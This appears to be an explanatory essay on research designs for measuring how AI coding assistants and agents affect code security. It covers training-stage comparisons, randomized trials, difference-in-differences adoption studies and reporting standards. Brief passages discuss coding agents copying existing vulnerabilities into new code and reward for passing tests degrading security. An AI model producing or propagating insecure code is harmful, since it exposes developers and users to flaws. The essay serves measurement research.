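A company could give the same prompts to copies of a model saved after pretraining, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. No developer edits the answers, so over-trust cannot affect the result. If 50% of the working solutions contained a security flaw after pretraining, 30% after fine-tuning and 45% after reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning would have undone most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

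The comparison should use only working solutions, or report them separately, because later training stages also make code work more often. The prompts should be unfinished programs, since a model that has only been pretrained may not follow instructions. PurpCode and SecureVibe reported results by stage, but their training was meant to improve security. An ordinary commercial assistant would be a better test of whether rewarding working code harms security.

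Comparing copies of a model from different training stages cannot by itself isolate the effect of the pretraining data, because every later copy inherits what the model learned from that data. Researchers would have to change the data as well. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* divides safety measures in pretraining into changes to the data and changes to the learning signal. An experiment could train four small models, one for each combination of original or changed pretraining data and original or changed reward in later training.

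| | Reward for passing tests | Reward for tests and security |
|---|---|---|
| All public code | Model A | Model B |
| Insecure code removed | Model C | Model D |

Comparing A with C shows the effect of the data, and comparing A with B shows the effect of the reward. If B and D were equally secure, a good reward might make filtering unnecessary.

A study that changes the training data and the training method at the same time can't separate their effects. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) introduces a new dataset and a new training method and compares the result with ordinary instruction-tuned models, so a gain could come from either change.

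The project's existing code also affects the security of an assistant's code, and researchers can vary it without retraining the model. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tests whether agents copy flaws they find while reading a project. It uses 96 tasks in artificial projects, as well as locations in real C and C++ projects where memory flaws are known to exist. It also tests whether flaws unrelated to the task make the new code less secure, which would suggest that agents pick up general carelessness as well as specific patterns.

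### Assigning assistants, warnings and review at random

A factorial trial tests several changes at once by giving different groups different combinations of them. An early example is *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, which told half its participants to store passwords securely and divided each half between two web frameworks, only one of which had built-in support for secure storage.

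A trial of coding assistants could test every combination of three choices: an ordinary or a safer model, warnings or no warnings, and review by a second developer or no review. This makes eight groups, but every participant counts in all three comparisons. The two models should look identical to the developers, so that a model's reputation does not affect how carefully they check its code.

To isolate over-trust, researchers could give all developers the same suggestions but tell half of them that the model had excellent security scores. Any difference between the two groups' finished code would then come from how they treated the suggestions.

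Asking people how much they trust a tool is a poor substitute for checking the security of the code they submit. According to Jost and colleagues, participants in Oh and colleagues' experiment trusted code completion tools more than tools that write blocks of code, even though the block-writing tools led to more insecure submissions.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Jost and colleagues had 159 developers in three groups. A trial would need about 350 on each side of a comparison to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in flawed solutions from 40% to 30%. Testing whether warnings help more with one model than with the other would take several times as many.

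Researchers also have to keep the groups comparable after assigning them. Jost and colleagues excluded 30 people who completed the study but broke its rules about AI use. Seven had been assigned to work without AI, 14 to use free Gemini and nine to use paid Gemini. Developers who ignore an assigned tool may be more skilled than those who use it, so a trial should also report results for all participants in their assigned groups.

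### Keeping the suggestion and the final code

Logs that record both the suggestion and the finished code let researchers measure s and a directly. Suppose a log has 1,000 suggestions, of which 200 contain a flaw, and 80 of those flaws remain in the finished code. Then s, the share of suggestions that contain a flaw, is 20%, and a, the share of those flaws that remain, is 40%. If developers also added one flaw to each of 24 of the 800 safe suggestions, they introduced 24 of the 104 flaws in the finished code.

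Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Conversation to Contribution* that such data can be collected. They found 13,360 saved conversations with assistants in 1,356 open-source projects and linked them to the projects' histories. Developers made a commit after nearly all of the conversations, but a commit can contain other work, so a security study would need to match individual lines of code to the conversations. Developers who publish their conversations may also be unusually careful or careless.

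Logs do not show what a developer would have written without the assistant. Combining logs with random assignment of access to the assistant would show both its total effect and how much of that effect came from suggestions that people failed to correct.

### Comparing projects before and after adoption

Laboratory trials cannot show how an assistant changes thousands of projects over months. Comparing projects before and after they adopt a tool does not isolate the tool's effect, because people often adopt one when they are about to do more work. Khosravani and Mockus counted 151 commits in four projects during the six months before the projects adopted OpenHands and 752 in the period after. The agent may have caused much of that increase, but some may have been planned work.

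A difference-in-differences study subtracts the change in similar projects over the same months. Here is an invented example.

| Serious flaws per project | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopt the tool | 20 | 27 | +7 |
| Similar projects that do not | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| Estimated effect | | | +4 |

Looking only at the change among adopters would give an effect of 7, and comparing the two groups only after adoption would give 12. The estimate of 4 is right if the adopters would also have gained 3 flaws without the tool. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption.

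Projects adopt tools at different times, which is called staggered adoption. Until June, a project that adopts a tool that month can therefore serve as a comparison for one that adopted it in March. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) applies this idea to developers at one company, aligning their output by the month each started using AI.

An older statistical method can mislead because it also uses projects that have already adopted the tool as comparisons. If the tool adds two flaws a month to an early adopter and three to a late adopter in its first month of use, subtracting the early adopter's two makes the effect on the late adopter look like one flaw.

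### The study of Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used staggered adoption to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It covered 806 GitHub projects with at least ten stars that had added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025. The comparison group was 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and similar activity over the previous six months.

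| Outcome | Average change | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | No significant change | Up 55% in the first month, then fading |
| Lines added | +29% | Three to five times as many in the first month, no gain after two |
| Scanner warnings | +30% | Persistent |
| Code complexity | +42% | Persistent |
| Duplicated lines | No significant change | |

The speed gains disappeared within about two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. The settings file shows that someone set up Cursor, but not how much the project used it. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the results show the effect of adding Cursor to normal practice in 2024 and 2025, not the effect of AI compared with no AI.

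The main analysis used warnings from SonarQube, a scanner that covers reliability and maintainability as well as security, and did not measure security separately. In a sample described in the paper's appendix, new security warnings more than doubled after adoption, from 1.78 to 3.76 per project per month, but He and colleagues present this only as a description because the sample was incomplete and had no comparison group. Security made up only about 1.5% of the new warnings after adoption, so we can infer very little about security from the overall 30% rise in warnings.

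Even that 30% increase is uncertain, because another method suited to staggered adoption estimated a 10% fall in warnings, which was not statistically significant. In their paper, He and colleagues suggest that this method was less precise because few projects adopted Cursor in any one month, and that it adjusted for fewer later changes in the projects. But the likely ranges of the two estimates (18% to 44% more warnings, and 30% fewer to 14% more) do not overlap, so imprecision alone does not explain the difference well.

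In a further analysis that accounted for each project's earlier values, warnings mostly tracked the size of the code, and Cursor had no significant additional effect. Cursor may therefore add problems mainly by adding code. But the main estimate also adjusts for the number of lines, so it is unclear why the two results differ.

### Newer studies, including changes of model

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same approach to coding agents. Warnings rose by about 18% in projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool. The estimate was similar for projects that already used AI editors, but it was not statistically significant. Some of the differences between adopting and comparison projects appeared before adoption, which weakens the case that agents caused them. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) studied structural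 problems in Java projects. Neither paper estimates a separate effect on security.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) re-examined 509 of the projects in Agarwal and colleagues' study and found a smaller loss of quality in those that published instructions for AI tools. If the instructions caused the difference, adding them would be an easy remedy. However, those projects were also much more popular, so better general practices might explain the result.

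Adoption studies measure s, a and the amount of code together. Changing the model while keeping the developers and projects the same comes closer to isolating s. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

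The switch was nearly complete. Fable 5 appeared in 82% of the first group's labelled pull requests before the suspension and in 0.9% during it. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment, but that ban coincided with a rise in searches for VPNs, which people can use to get around it.

Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also studied five model upgrades and found no significant change in merge rates or in the share of pull requests that failed automated checks. Well over 90% of the pull requests were merged, so the merge rate had little room to rise.

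Hua did not measure security, but has released the data, so other researchers could scan the same pull requests for flaws. Nineteen days is a short time for habits to change, so any difference in flaws would probably come mostly from the model, although some developers may have checked the weaker model's code more carefully. Often nobody else checked it. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else.

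### The least a convincing study must report

Flaw counts need to be divided by several measures of output, because AI does not increase them all equally. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate that successive AI tools, up to autonomous agents, raised developers' commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. With those increases, an 80% rise in total flaws would mean fewer flaws per commit but more per project and per release. Raw counts can mislead even in a trial. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023) found slightly more flaws with Copilot than without it on both tasks (25 against 21, and 52 against 48), but this means little without the number and length of the solutions.

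The study also needs a human baseline from the same months and projects. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) paired each agent-written pull request with the human one closest in time from the same project, preferring one of similar size. They studied wasteful use of computing resources, but the same pairing would work for security.

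Studies that compare pull requests from AI agents and people need to check authorship in both groups. Barrak and colleagues found that automation bots had opened about a third of the pull requests that appeared to be human, and that 12.3% of the rest had traces of AI agents. If agents introduced a flaw in 6% of pull requests, people in 4% and bots in none, the true ratio of agents' flaw rate to people's would be 1.5. With a baseline as contaminated as this one, it would appear to be 2.1, because the bots would lower the baseline's flaw rate by more than the hidden AI code would raise it.

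Researchers also need to compare labels with a more direct record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* uses the company's usage logs instead of labels on pull requests. Hua checked 200 pull requests, and in at least 96% of them the description and the commits named the same model, though this does not show which lines the model wrote.

Someone then has to confirm the flaws, ideally without knowing who wrote the code. Mousavi and colleagues found that a respected scanner missed relevant mistakes, so they had two people independently review every solution. Reviewing every solution is impractical for thousands of projects, but researchers could review a random sample of flagged and unflagged code to estimate how often the scanner is wrong for each group.

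Finally, the study has to follow flaws after release for the same length of time in both groups. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) collected the outcomes of human pull requests later, so it could observe some of them for eleven months longer than agents' pull requests from the same day. In a security study, the extra months would give people more time to find and fix flaws in the human code. Researchers should report how many flaws people fixed, how quickly, and how many remained at the end, since the lifetime of a remaining flaw is unknown.
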